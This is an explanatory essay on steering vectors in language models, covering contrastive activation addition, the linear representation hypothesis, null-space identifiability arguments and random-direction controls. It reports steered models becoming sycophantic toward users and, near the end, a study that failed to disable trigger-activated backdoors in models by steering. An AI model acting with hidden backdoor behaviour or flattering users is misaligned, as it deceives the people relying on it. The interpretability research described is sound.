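# Steering vectors as evidence about a language model's internal representations

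## How steering vectors are made and what is claimed from them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activity while the model runs, to shift its output toward some trait or topic. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, don't change. For example, one vector makes a chatbot agree more readily with its user, and another turns whatever it writes toward weddings. Most of the basic methods date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers who developed them mainly wanted a way to control models that took little compute. Many also concluded that if adding a vector makes a model more sycophantic, the model represents sycophancy along that vector's direction. This inference is weaker than it looks, for reasons that depend on what researchers add and where they add it.

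### Activations and the residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then works on these lists in order. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the process as a running sum. Each layer takes the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

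xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the list that reaches layer l, and fₗ is that layer's contribution. The layer computes fₗ from xₗ and, through units called attention heads, from the lists at earlier tokens. The list that leaves the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds its output to the activation at each position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, an activation has 1,600 unlabeled entries, so it is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a steering vector is an arrow in that space. Later layers all work from the running sum, so anything a researcher adds at layer 13 remains available to the layers above it, and a single addition can alter what the model writes.

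### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Many later studies build on contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. Their raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For sycophancy, the question states a user's opinion and one option agrees with it. From each question they make two texts that are identical except for the last step: one ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They run the model on both, record the activation at the letter, subtract, and average over all n pairs:

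v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Since the texts in a pair share the whole question, most of what the activation holds about the question cancels. The answer letter differs within each pair, so it drops out of the average only if "A" and "B" stand for the sycophantic answer about equally often. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations and found that the activations always clustered by letter. Clusters by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the model's layers (for refusal in the smaller model, quite suddenly at layer 10).

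Next comes the choice of layer. The team tried every layer with strengths of +1 and −1 and looked for the largest effect on 50 held-out questions. In the 7-billion model the best layer was 13, in the larger one usually 14 or 15. So the layer is itself fitted to the behavioural result, and a large effect there is no independent sign of where the model keeps the concept. Then, while the model generates its answer, they edit the activation at that layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

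h′ = h + αv

The strength α can be negative. Large values spoil the text, which in practice limits how hard one can push.

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that three pairs give these activations:

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (3, 1, 0) |

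The mean difference is v = (2, 1, 0). If the model's activation is h = (1, 2, 4) while it answers a new user, steering with α = 2 changes it to (5, 4, 4), and α = −1 changes it to (−1, 1, 4). Some researchers, including Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) in *SteerCheck*, first scale v to length 1. Here that gives roughly (0.89, 0.45, 0), and the α = 2 change then needs a strength of about 4.47.

Averaging removed the third number, which went up in one pair and down in another, and kept the second, which rose by 1 every time. The second number may track sycophancy, or it may track warm phrasing, which happened to appear in every sycophantic answer in the set. The mean keeps whatever differences the pairs have in common, so it cannot separate a concept from other features that consistently accompany it in those pairs.

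Steering can greatly change the real model's answer. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the 7-billion-parameter model calls this a great idea and praises it for reducing cooking and cleaning up. At strength −2, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat.

### Other ways to get a vector

A few months before CAA, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. Its method, Activation Addition, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for the other, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the scaled difference to the activations in a new run. Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2%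 to more than 90%. CAA is in effect the same method with hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any one pair.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also start from differences between paired activations, but they use the first principal component, the axis along which the differences vary most, instead of the mean. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. Li and colleagues' method, Inference-Time Intervention, works on individual attention heads. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations, on every head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. They then shifted the activations of only the heads whose probes did best.

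A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) write the assumed structure of an activation h as h = b + Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ, where b is a constant, each Wᵢ is a direction and xᵢ is the amount of that direction in the activation. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. Instead, someone names each direction after inspecting the texts on which its xᵢ is large. The best-known example is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into its answers.

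Researchers can also search directly for a vector that produces the wanted output, without reading activations. Subramani and colleagues did this in 2022 with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains models. Dunefsky and Cohan, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, later optimised vectors on a single training example, partly because large contrastive datasets may pick up spurious correlations, like the warm phrasing above. Optimised vectors have their own weakness as evidence, because they are selected for their effect on the output and need not resemble anything that happens inside the model on ordinary text.

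### What "inference-only" means

An *inference-only intervention* changes a model's activations during a run without changing its weights. Steering with a vector trained by gradient descent still counts as inference-only, as long as the training adjusted only the vector. Zou and colleagues describe another method, which trains small additional weight matrices until the model's activations match a steered target. This method can use the same vectors, but it is not inference-only because the new matrices become part of the model.

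The distinction between steering a model and editing its weights is partly a matter of convention. Li and colleagues point out that adding one constant vector at a layer amounts to changing a bias term, a constant that the layer can add anyway, and they released a Llama 2 model with the edit built in. This works when the vector is added at every token position. CAA adds it only after the prompt, so a changed bias would not reproduce CAA exactly. Freezing the weights guarantees that the steered model responds to the vector with mechanisms that the unsteered model already had, but the vector may still put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

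### The linear representation hypothesis

Inferring representation from steering relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identified three ideas that go by this name. On the subspace reading, the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". On the measurement reading, a linear formula applied to the activation gives the probability that the concept holds. On the intervention reading, a vector represents a concept if adding it changes that concept and leaves others alone, so a steering result that changes only the target concept establishes representation by definition.

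Park and colleagues proved that the three readings connect. Under their theorem about steering, adding a growing multiple of the male-to-female representation to the vector from which the model computes the next word raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king". It does not change the choice between English and French, which can vary independently of gender. A steering experiment needs the converse, that a vector with these effects represents the concept. Their accompanying lemma sets a much harder condition for this. The vector must leave enough independent concepts unchanged that these, together with the target, span the whole space. In a model with the dimensions of GPT-2-XL, that means 1,599 other concepts.

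Steering studies check a few side effects. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, tested general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark, where the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.64 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.58 with it subtracted. This is useful for someone who wants to deploy the vector, but it falls far short of the condition in the lemma.

The theorem also covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) emphasize this limit in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because experimenters consistently find the clearest linear structure and the best steering in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that models represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples,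 such as several models that place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be treated as one the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs, which would make it possible to refute. Stated this way, evidence for a gender direction in the last layer of one model lends little support to a sycophancy direction in the middle of another, though researchers appeal to the general hypothesis to justify their tools in a substantial share of the literature.

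### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the three-dimensional example, a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 1.5 sorts all six activations correctly. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. If no later layer uses the first number, the probe will still be right, but changing that number will have no effect on the model's output.

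Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between the formation of a representation and its use, and they complain that the literature often conflates the two. Probes provide evidence about formation, while interventions such as steering provide evidence about use, since they show whether the later layers respond to a change in the activation.

A probe can classify a model's representations accurately but have little effect when its weights are used for steering. The best probe that Li and colleagues trained classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy. Steering along the probes' weights raised a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness only from 30.5% to 34.8%. Steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%, and a random direction raised it to 31.2%. Zou and colleagues also warn that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling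 it.

There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish probes from steering vectors. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues show that they are different kinds of object, because they change differently when the coordinates of the activation space change. Suppose someone measures the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, so that every first number becomes ten times bigger. The steering vector (2, 1, 0) becomes (20, 1, 0), but a probe with weights (2, 1, 0) has to become (0.2, 1, 0) to give the same readings as before. Fixing a way of measuring lengths and angles makes it possible to match probes with steering vectors, but that is an extra assumption. Without it, evidence for a probe direction is not evidence for the steering vector that resembles it.

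### Five claims about a sycophancy direction

If a team computes v from sycophancy pairs and calls it "the sycophancy direction", they could be making any of five claims.

The *control claim* is that adding v changes behaviour as intended. Even this claim has to be stated for a particular model, strength and measure. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 7-billion-parameter model's free-form answers for sycophancy on a scale that runs to 10, and the average rating rose from 0.26 to 0.58 to 1.26 as the strength went from −1 to 0 to +1. On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at the same strengths. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability, as intended, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly.

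The *specificity claim* is that v changes sycophancy more than comparable vectors do, because of the concept used to make it. This claim can be false even when the control claim is true. For example, the vector (2, 1, 0) might have its whole effect through its second number. If that number tracks warm phrasing, a vector built from friendly and unfriendly weather reports might have worked as well. Or adding the vector might disrupt the model in a way that makes disagreement less likely. To guard against these possibilities, researchers usually test a *comparison direction*, another vector (often a random one) applied in the same way. The result can depend on which comparison they choose, as Luo and colleagues found with a vector against sycophancy in the model Qwen3-14B. Its average effect was larger than that of all 320 random directions, but it did not meet their threshold against vectors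 built from the same pairs with the signs scrambled.

The *representation claim* is that the unsteered model encodes sycophancy along v. This can be false even if the vector owes its special power to the sycophancy in its training pairs. In CAA the experimenter writes the agreeing letter into the text, so the recorded activation comes from a model processing an answer already given. Panickssery and colleagues found that the model then typically goes on to justify that answer, even where it would normally disagree with the user. When a model is about to flatter a user without being given the answer, its activation may differ along another direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that different prompt formats yield vectors that point in different directions and steer about equally well, so it is awkward to call any one of them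 *the* direction.

Unsteered runs would give more direct evidence if their activations aligned with v only when the model was being sycophantic. Panickssery and colleagues did a similar check for refusal and found that activations on phrases like "I cannot help" aligned with the vector, but they illustrated this with selected answers. A direction may also track a concept that is close to the one in its label but not the same. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on Othello games, in which probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. Similarly, a sycophancy direction could encode whether the user has stated an opinion.

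The *use claim* is that the unsteered model's later computation uses this direction as a representation of sycophancy. This doesn't follow from the representation claim, because the model might encode sycophancy along v but produce its flattery by some other route. Steering tests the use claim more directly than a probe does, but it shows how the later layers respond to a steering strength that the experimenter chose. On ordinary text, the activation may vary along v within a much narrower range, too narrow to alter the answer. Zou and colleagues list two further tests that would help. One removes the component along v and checks whether sycophancy falls. The other removes the concept completely, then restores that component and checks whether sycophancy returns. Their own experiments were mainly of the other two kinds on their list, correlation and stimulation or suppression, and much of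 the steering literature has the same emphasis.

The *origin claim* is about when in training, or through which stage of it, the representation arose. How a finished model uses v doesn't settle this. A sycophancy direction might come from the general text of the first stage, which contains flattery, or from the later training that rewards answers people like. Panickssery and colleagues could compare the two stages because Meta had released both the *base model*, trained on general text, and the *post-trained model*, which further training had turned into an assistant. Vectors from the base model also steered the post-trained model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that at least part of the relevant structure existed before the assistant training began. Finding out when in the first stage that structure formed requires *checkpoints*, saved copies of the weights from points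 during training. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theory about language models, describes a study that used checkpoints and found that probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in the training on general text.

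## Whether a change in behaviour singles out one direction

The claim that a model encodes sycophancy along v singles out one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. A steering result can support that claim only if vectors pointing in other directions would have changed the behaviour differently. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this condition fails, because for any steering vector infinitely many others would have the same effect. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if data of the available kind could in principle distinguish its true value from every other value, so the paper's thesis is that steering vectors are non-identifiable.

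### The null-space argument

Take a model partway through a run, with activation h at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. The remaining layers turn h into *logits*, raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, which the model then converts into next-token probabilities. If someone nudges one entry of h slightly, each logit changes by some amount. The *Jacobian*, J, is the table of these sensitivities, with a row for every token and a column for every entry of h. For a small push αv,

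logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The *null space* of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. These are the pushes that, to this approximation, leave every logit where it was. If v₀ is one of them, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits. So does v + βv₀ for any number β, which gives infinitely many vectors, nearly all of them pointing in different directions.

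Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations and its two outputs are the first two coordinates. The matrix J, which maps changes in activations to changes in outputs, then has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its null space is the third axis. Steering with (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 5) or (2, 0, 50) changes the outputs by the same amount, (2, 0). The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Between (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) it is about 0.37, and between (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 50) it is about 0.04. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can't tell which of these vectors was used.

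In this example, we can infer from the text only the pair (2, 0), the part of the vector that the later layers respond to. That is enough for the use claim, because a coordinate that later layers ignore can't affect how the model uses the concept. It supports the representation claim less well, because the third coordinate might hold information about sycophancy that no later layer uses, or it might hold none, and steering can't distinguish these cases.

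Reading the activations can distinguish between vectors that have the same effect on behaviour. If unsteered activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers differ in the first coordinate and never in the third, that is a good reason to prefer (2, 0, 0). Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a researcher who can read a layer's activations, but their formal definition counts two vectors as equivalent whenever the outputs match. Their theorem therefore limits what anyone can infer from behaviour, and leaves open what the activations might add.

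It also doesn't follow that contrastive activation addition gives an arbitrary answer, since a set of pairs has exactly one mean difference. The warm phrasing example illustrated the difficulty with that vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects this difficulty with *superposition*, the storage of many features in overlapping parts of the activation space.

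### When two vectors really are equivalent

The argument requires a null space that contains more than the zero vector, and the shape of J doesn't guarantee one. With the rough sizes that Venkatesh and Kurapath use, J has 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so its rows could easily be varied enough that a push in any direction changes the output. They expect the rows to be less varied than this in practice, because a model's outputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible outputs. They propose counting a direction as null if its effect falls below a threshold, such as one ten-thousandth of the largest effect. Such a direction can still have a weak effect, so adding a little of it to v makes no practical difference, but adding an enormous multiple eventually would.

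Some models have an exact null direction. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of an activation's entries before each later computation that uses the activation, so adding the same number to every entry changes nothing, on any prompt and at any strength. So, strictly speaking, no steering vector for GPT-2-XL is identifiable from behaviour. But this is one known direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a researcher can remove a steering vector's component along it. Llama and Qwen models don't subtract the mean, so they don't have this null direction.

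J also changes with the prompt, because the sensitivities depend on the activation where they are measured. Suppose the outputs depend on the first two coordinates on one prompt and on the last two on another. The vector (0, 0, 5) does nothing on the first prompt and has a clear effect on the second. The two null spaces are the third axis and the first axis, which share only the zero vector, so these two prompts together remove the ambiguity. For v and v + v₀ to act alike everywhere, v₀ has to lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. This also has to hold at every token the model generates, since each one brings a new activation and a new J.

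Venkatesh and Kurapath show that testing a vector on extra prompts doesn't help single out one direction if all the prompts share a null space. They illustrate this with prompts that all reveal the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions. The illustration assumes a shared null space, but whether real prompts share one is in dispute. If they don't, testing a vector on very different prompts would rule out many of the other vectors that produce the same change in behaviour on the original prompts.

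The proof also applies only to small pushes, because it relies on an approximation that Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge holds only near the original activation. Suppose a logit equals h₁ + h₃², and h₃ starts at 0. The slope in the third coordinate is zero there, so (0, 0, 5) is in the null space. Adding a hundredth of this vector raises the logit by only 0.0025, but adding the whole vector raises it by 25. Steering takes pushes large enough to change what the model writes, so the approximation may not hold.

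They give a second argument that doesn't depend on small pushes. If we multiply every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix A, and multiply the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ to undo it, the model produces the same text as before, but its steering vector is now Av. As they point out, this requires changing the model's weights. The argument therefore compares two different models that behave identically, much like the earlier change of units that separated probes from steering vectors. It doesn't provide an alternative to v within the model that a researcher is steering.

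### The experiments with added orthogonal directions

To test whether the ambiguity shows up in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 12 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16. An earlier version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour, and the current one covers five traits. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional message about technology trends and a request for a casual one, and took the mean difference in activation at the last token as the steering vector v. They then added random directions perpendicular to v, one at a time, and compared the resulting text with the text the model wrote when steered with v alone. In the earlier version, they used 100 new prompts with ten samples each, and scored the text by counting words typical of the trait and measuring features such as sentence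 length.

Their main measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 marks a small effect. These are the earlier version's results with ten random directions per trait:

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d, v against the sum | Correlation of scores | Score with the random direction alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
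| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

With five traits, the mean d was again mostly below 0.2, although it reached about 0.7 in another experiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the vectors are observationally equivalent, but these results don't support that conclusion well.

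One problem is that they added a random direction of length 1 to v without reporting the length of v. If v also had length 1, the sum points well away from v, with a cosine of 0.71 between them. If v had length 10, the cosine is 0.995 and the experiment compares v with a near copy of itself. The earlier version also describes scaling the random part so that the sum is about as long as v, which makes the problem worse. By Pythagoras, if the sum is only 1% longer than v, the part perpendicular to v is 14% as long as v, and the cosine between the sum and v is 0.99.

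The last column of the table raises a more basic doubt about whether v steered the model at all. If the random direction lay in the null space, adding it alone would leave the model unsteered, and the text should be clearly less formal than under v. Instead it scored about the same. Random directions may make these models as formal, polite and funny as vectors built for the purpose, which would weaken the specificity claim but also mean that the random directions were not null. Or neither vector may have moved the scores much from their unsteered values, which would also put every d close to zero. Cohen's d can't distinguish these possibilities here because it compares the two steered conditions with each other. Comparing each condition with unsteered text, trait by trait, could distinguish them.

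The current version includes a more direct check, which counts against the null-space explanation. An orthogonal vector of the same length as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did. Even in the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that only 20 to 25% of a random direction (by squared length) falls in the null space. They suggest that the rest affects the logits in a scattered way that doesn't add up to a change in meaning. This is plausible, but it is a different claim from the one they proved. It would mean that a coarse measure of style misses the difference between two vectors, not that the model's outputs are the same.

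In the current version, they estimate the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, without computing J. This is also a weakness, because a direction along which activations hardly vary on ordinary text may still have a large effect when someone steers along it.

Even if both vectors had clearly steered the model, a small d would not establish that they are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to exclude a difference of that size. The scoring should also be sensitive enough to detect one. Venkatesh and Kurapath call their word-based scores a conservative test because vectors that differ on such a score certainly differ in their full output. This reasoning holds for showing a difference, but a crude score can miss differences, which makes equivalence easier to claim.

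Two vectors can also produce similar averages but different individual results. Venkatesh and Kurapath predicted that equivalent vectors would give a small d and highly correlated scores, but the correlations in the table range from 0.016 to 0.414. Random sampling explains some of the gap, since even two runs with the same vector would not correlate perfectly. Without knowing how well two such runs correlate, it is hard to tell whether the prediction of high correlation failed or the scores were too noisy to test it.

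They also compared two methods of making a vector from the same data, the mean difference and the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The sign means little, because either end of a principal component can count as positive, but even the closest pair was far from parallel. This is good evidence that "the formality direction" depends on the method. It is evidence of non-identifiability only if both vectors steer equally well. The mismatch may also have a simpler explanation. Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean, and if that removes the mean difference, the first component describes how the pairs vary around it and need not point along it.

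The proof shows how distinct vectors could be equivalent, but the experiments show equivalence only for a small perturbation and on a rough measure of style. Steering successfully with v doesn't test the alternatives, so a researcher who relies on steering alone still has no argument that v is unique. Researchers usually try a few random directions, but these cover very few of the alternatives, and what the comparison can show depends on how closely those directions align with v.

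### One direction that steers toward four tasks

The same inference can fail in the opposite way, if one direction has several unrelated effects. In the note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed such cases in commonly used language models. He learned a single vector that, at each of four strengths, steers toward a different task and not toward the other three. One of the tasks is to respond with negative sentiment to requests such as "write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop". Another language model judged the sentiment.

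A second experiment used two learned vectors, each of which steers the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt uses these results to test two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic gave in 2024 when clarifying the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that a vector's length gives the intensity of a feature, so more of the "Monday" direction means a stronger or more confident representation of Monday. The second is that features combine by addition. If both held for every direction, multiplying a vector by four should give more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should give both concepts together.

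A network could easily violate them. One unit in a later layer might respond only when the first coordinate is between 1 and 2, and another only when it is between 3 and 4. If the activation starts at (0, 0, 0), adding 1.5 times the vector (1, 0, 0) activates the first unit, and adding 3.5 times that vector activates the second. In the second experiment, a unit might respond only when the first and second coordinates are both high. Two vectors that each raise one of these coordinates would then activate it only when added together.

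In their theorem about null spaces, Venkatesh and Kurapath treat v and 4v as the same direction and ask only for identifiability "up to scaling". This is normal in this kind of mathematics, and harmless if effects grow in proportion to strength. But in Hewitt's first experiment, v and a multiple of v steer toward different tasks. So even if a researcher could show that v is the only direction that produces negative sentiment at strength 1, that direction might not stand for negative sentiment at other strengths.

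It is less clear whether any of this applies to CAA vectors. Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, training them to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for distorting the output probabilities. *Power Steering*, a post about finding steering vectors through Jacobians, raises the concern that optimised vectors can exploit nonlinearities and produce activations unlike those from ordinary text. One direction with four uses is also little evidence of how common such directions are, or of whether a mean difference, such as a CAA vector, is likely to be one.

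Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, but he sees no reason to call a mean difference or a sparse autoencoder direction more natural. He points out that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness is the deciding issue should define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he grants that such a definition may exist.

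Hewitt is right that averaging doesn't make an intervention natural. Adding a large multiple of a mean difference can also produce an activation that no text would, so the size of an edit matters. But better steering is evidence of better control, and the disagreement here is about what the model represents. A mean difference is at least computed from unsteered activations. An optimised vector need not resemble them, so its strange behaviour at other strengths doesn't refute a claim about what those activations encode. Hewitt's experiments do refute the general rule that a direction's effect at one strength shows what it means at every strength.

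An experiment could measure how often averaged vectors break that rule by adding them at many strengths and scoring the output for unrelated behaviours as well as the intended one. There is little evidence so far. Sycophancy dipped slightly when Panickssery and colleagues added their vector to the larger Llama 2 model, which shows that an averaged vector's effect need not keep rising, but this is a much smaller change than switching to another task. On adding vectors together, Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, who had difficulty steering toward several concepts at once and also found ways to improve it. Their difficulty suggests that the vectors interfere with each other, which is a milder failure than a sum that produces something unrelated to its parts.

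Hewitt accepts that linear probes and additive steering often work, and that some directions may be truly linear. But he objects to treating linearity as a fact that safety work can rely on, and recommends strong evaluations of each intervention instead.

### Assumptions that would restore uniqueness

Further assumptions might determine the direction if behaviour doesn't. According to the abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* in the ICLR 2026 listing, identifiability can be recovered under any of four assumptions: sparsity, statistical independence, consistency across layers, or validation in several environments. The theory behind the first two is well established in other fields, but in the current version, Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they tested none of the four on steering vectors.

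*Sparsity* means that the true vector has only a few non-zero entries. A researcher could then look for the vector that accounts for the change in the outputs and whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. In the three-dimensional example, this picks (2, 0, 0) over (2, 0, 5). But it would also pick (2, 0, 0) if the true vector were (2, 0, 5), because the outputs don't depend on the third coordinate. The mathematical guarantee excludes such cases by requiring J to approximately preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath say this condition typically doesn't hold automatically for a neural network's Jacobian. There is also little reason to expect a concept to occupy just a few of the 4,096 entries of an activation. It might be sparse in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, but then the recovered vector would depend on the dictionary.

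The *independence* assumption is that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the amount of some trait, and that these amounts vary independently. If at most one of the amounts follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover the directions from enough activations, apart from their order and scale. This evidence would come from the activations themselves, so it would avoid the null-space problem. But traits in real text are seldom independent. Formal writing tends to be polite, for example, and Venkatesh and Kurapath call independence an idealisation. The method also requires that no trait's direction be a combination of the others, which is impossible if superposition lets a model store more features than its activations have dimensions.

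*Consistency across layers* would require the vector at one layer, once carried forward through the model, to match the vector at the next. When the model's own processing connects the layers, this requirement cannot expose null components. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect it to, because a vector that is null at one layer will generally not be null at the next, but the model carries a null vector forward to another null vector. Let M be the matrix of sensitivities of one layer's activation to the activation before it. By the chain rule, the earlier Jacobian equals the later one multiplied by M. So if the earlier Jacobian gives zero for v₀, the later one must give zero for Mv₀. The same holds at every later layer. Consistency can rule out a null component only if the researcher connects the layers in some other way, for instance by extracting a separate vector from the activations at each layer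 and checking whether they agree.

Using *several environments* is closest to what experimenters could do now. They would build vectors from different kinds of prompts and keep only what the vectors have in common. If sycophantic answers are warm in one dataset and curt in another, the common part should not include warmth. The theory requires at least one more environment than there are traits, and the later layers must work the same way in all of them. Even then, it recovers the traits only up to an invertible transformation, so the result could be "formal plus polite" and "formal minus polite" instead of formality and politeness. Braun got vectors pointing in different directions from different prompt formats, which is not encouraging, although he didn't design his experiments to test this assumption. A researcher who kept only the common part of such vectors would still have to show that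 it steers as well as the original vectors.

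## Comparing a steering vector with random and shuffled directions

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a steering result needs a comparison before anyone can credit it to a concept. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changed the relations between characters, and steered two models along the probe's direction. In Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, subtracting the vector at 16 times the usual spread of activations along it cut the share of social events by about 24 percentage points, as intended. But adding the vector cut the share by the same amount. At this strength, all 30 stories in each condition had degenerated into text without any events, which counted as a share of zero.

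Reversing the vector was enough to expose that failure. In the other model, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion weights, adding the vector at strength 16 raised the share of social events by 17.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4, over 100 stories per condition. The comparison with a random vector was more informative here. A random vector of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction, lowered the share by 6.6 points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32, so roughly a quarter of the fall under subtraction may have come from pushing the model at all. At strength 16, the probe's direction still did clearly better than the random one, by 23.7 points when added and 17.8 when subtracted. As Jung and colleagues say, one random direction is a limited control, since another might have moved the score by a different amount or raised it.

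### Why random directions are easy to beat

Trying more random directions gives a better idea of what a random push does, but they all test nearly the same thing, because when the number of dimensions d is large, almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector v. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. If we choose the axes so that v lies along the first one, the cosine between the two vectors is the random vector's first entry, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d.

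Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 entries, so the cosine between a random direction and v has a standard deviation of 0.014. About 95% of random directions therefore have a cosine with v between −0.027 and 0.027, which puts them within two degrees of a right angle. If v was built from sycophancy pairs but tracks warm phrasing, none of the random directions is likely to be close to the direction for warm phrasing either, even if 3,000 are drawn instead of 300.

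A random direction is also unlikely to have much effect on any particular behaviour. For small pushes, the effect on a score is proportional to how much of the push lies along the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. By the same calculation, a random push in Qwen3-14B typically has about 1/72 of the largest effect possible for its length. A steering vector can have a larger effect than that even if it points only slightly along the gradient.

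Some vectors fail even this test. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Steering along a probe-derived direction worked no better than steering along random directions.

### Equal length is not an equal dose

Researchers most often give the comparison direction the same length as v, as Jung and colleagues did. Their Gemma stories show the weakness of this method. The random vector left every story intact at the strength where adding or subtracting the probe's direction destroyed them all. Someone who looked only at subtraction would have seen a large drop with the probe's direction and a working model with the random one, and might have called the effect specific.

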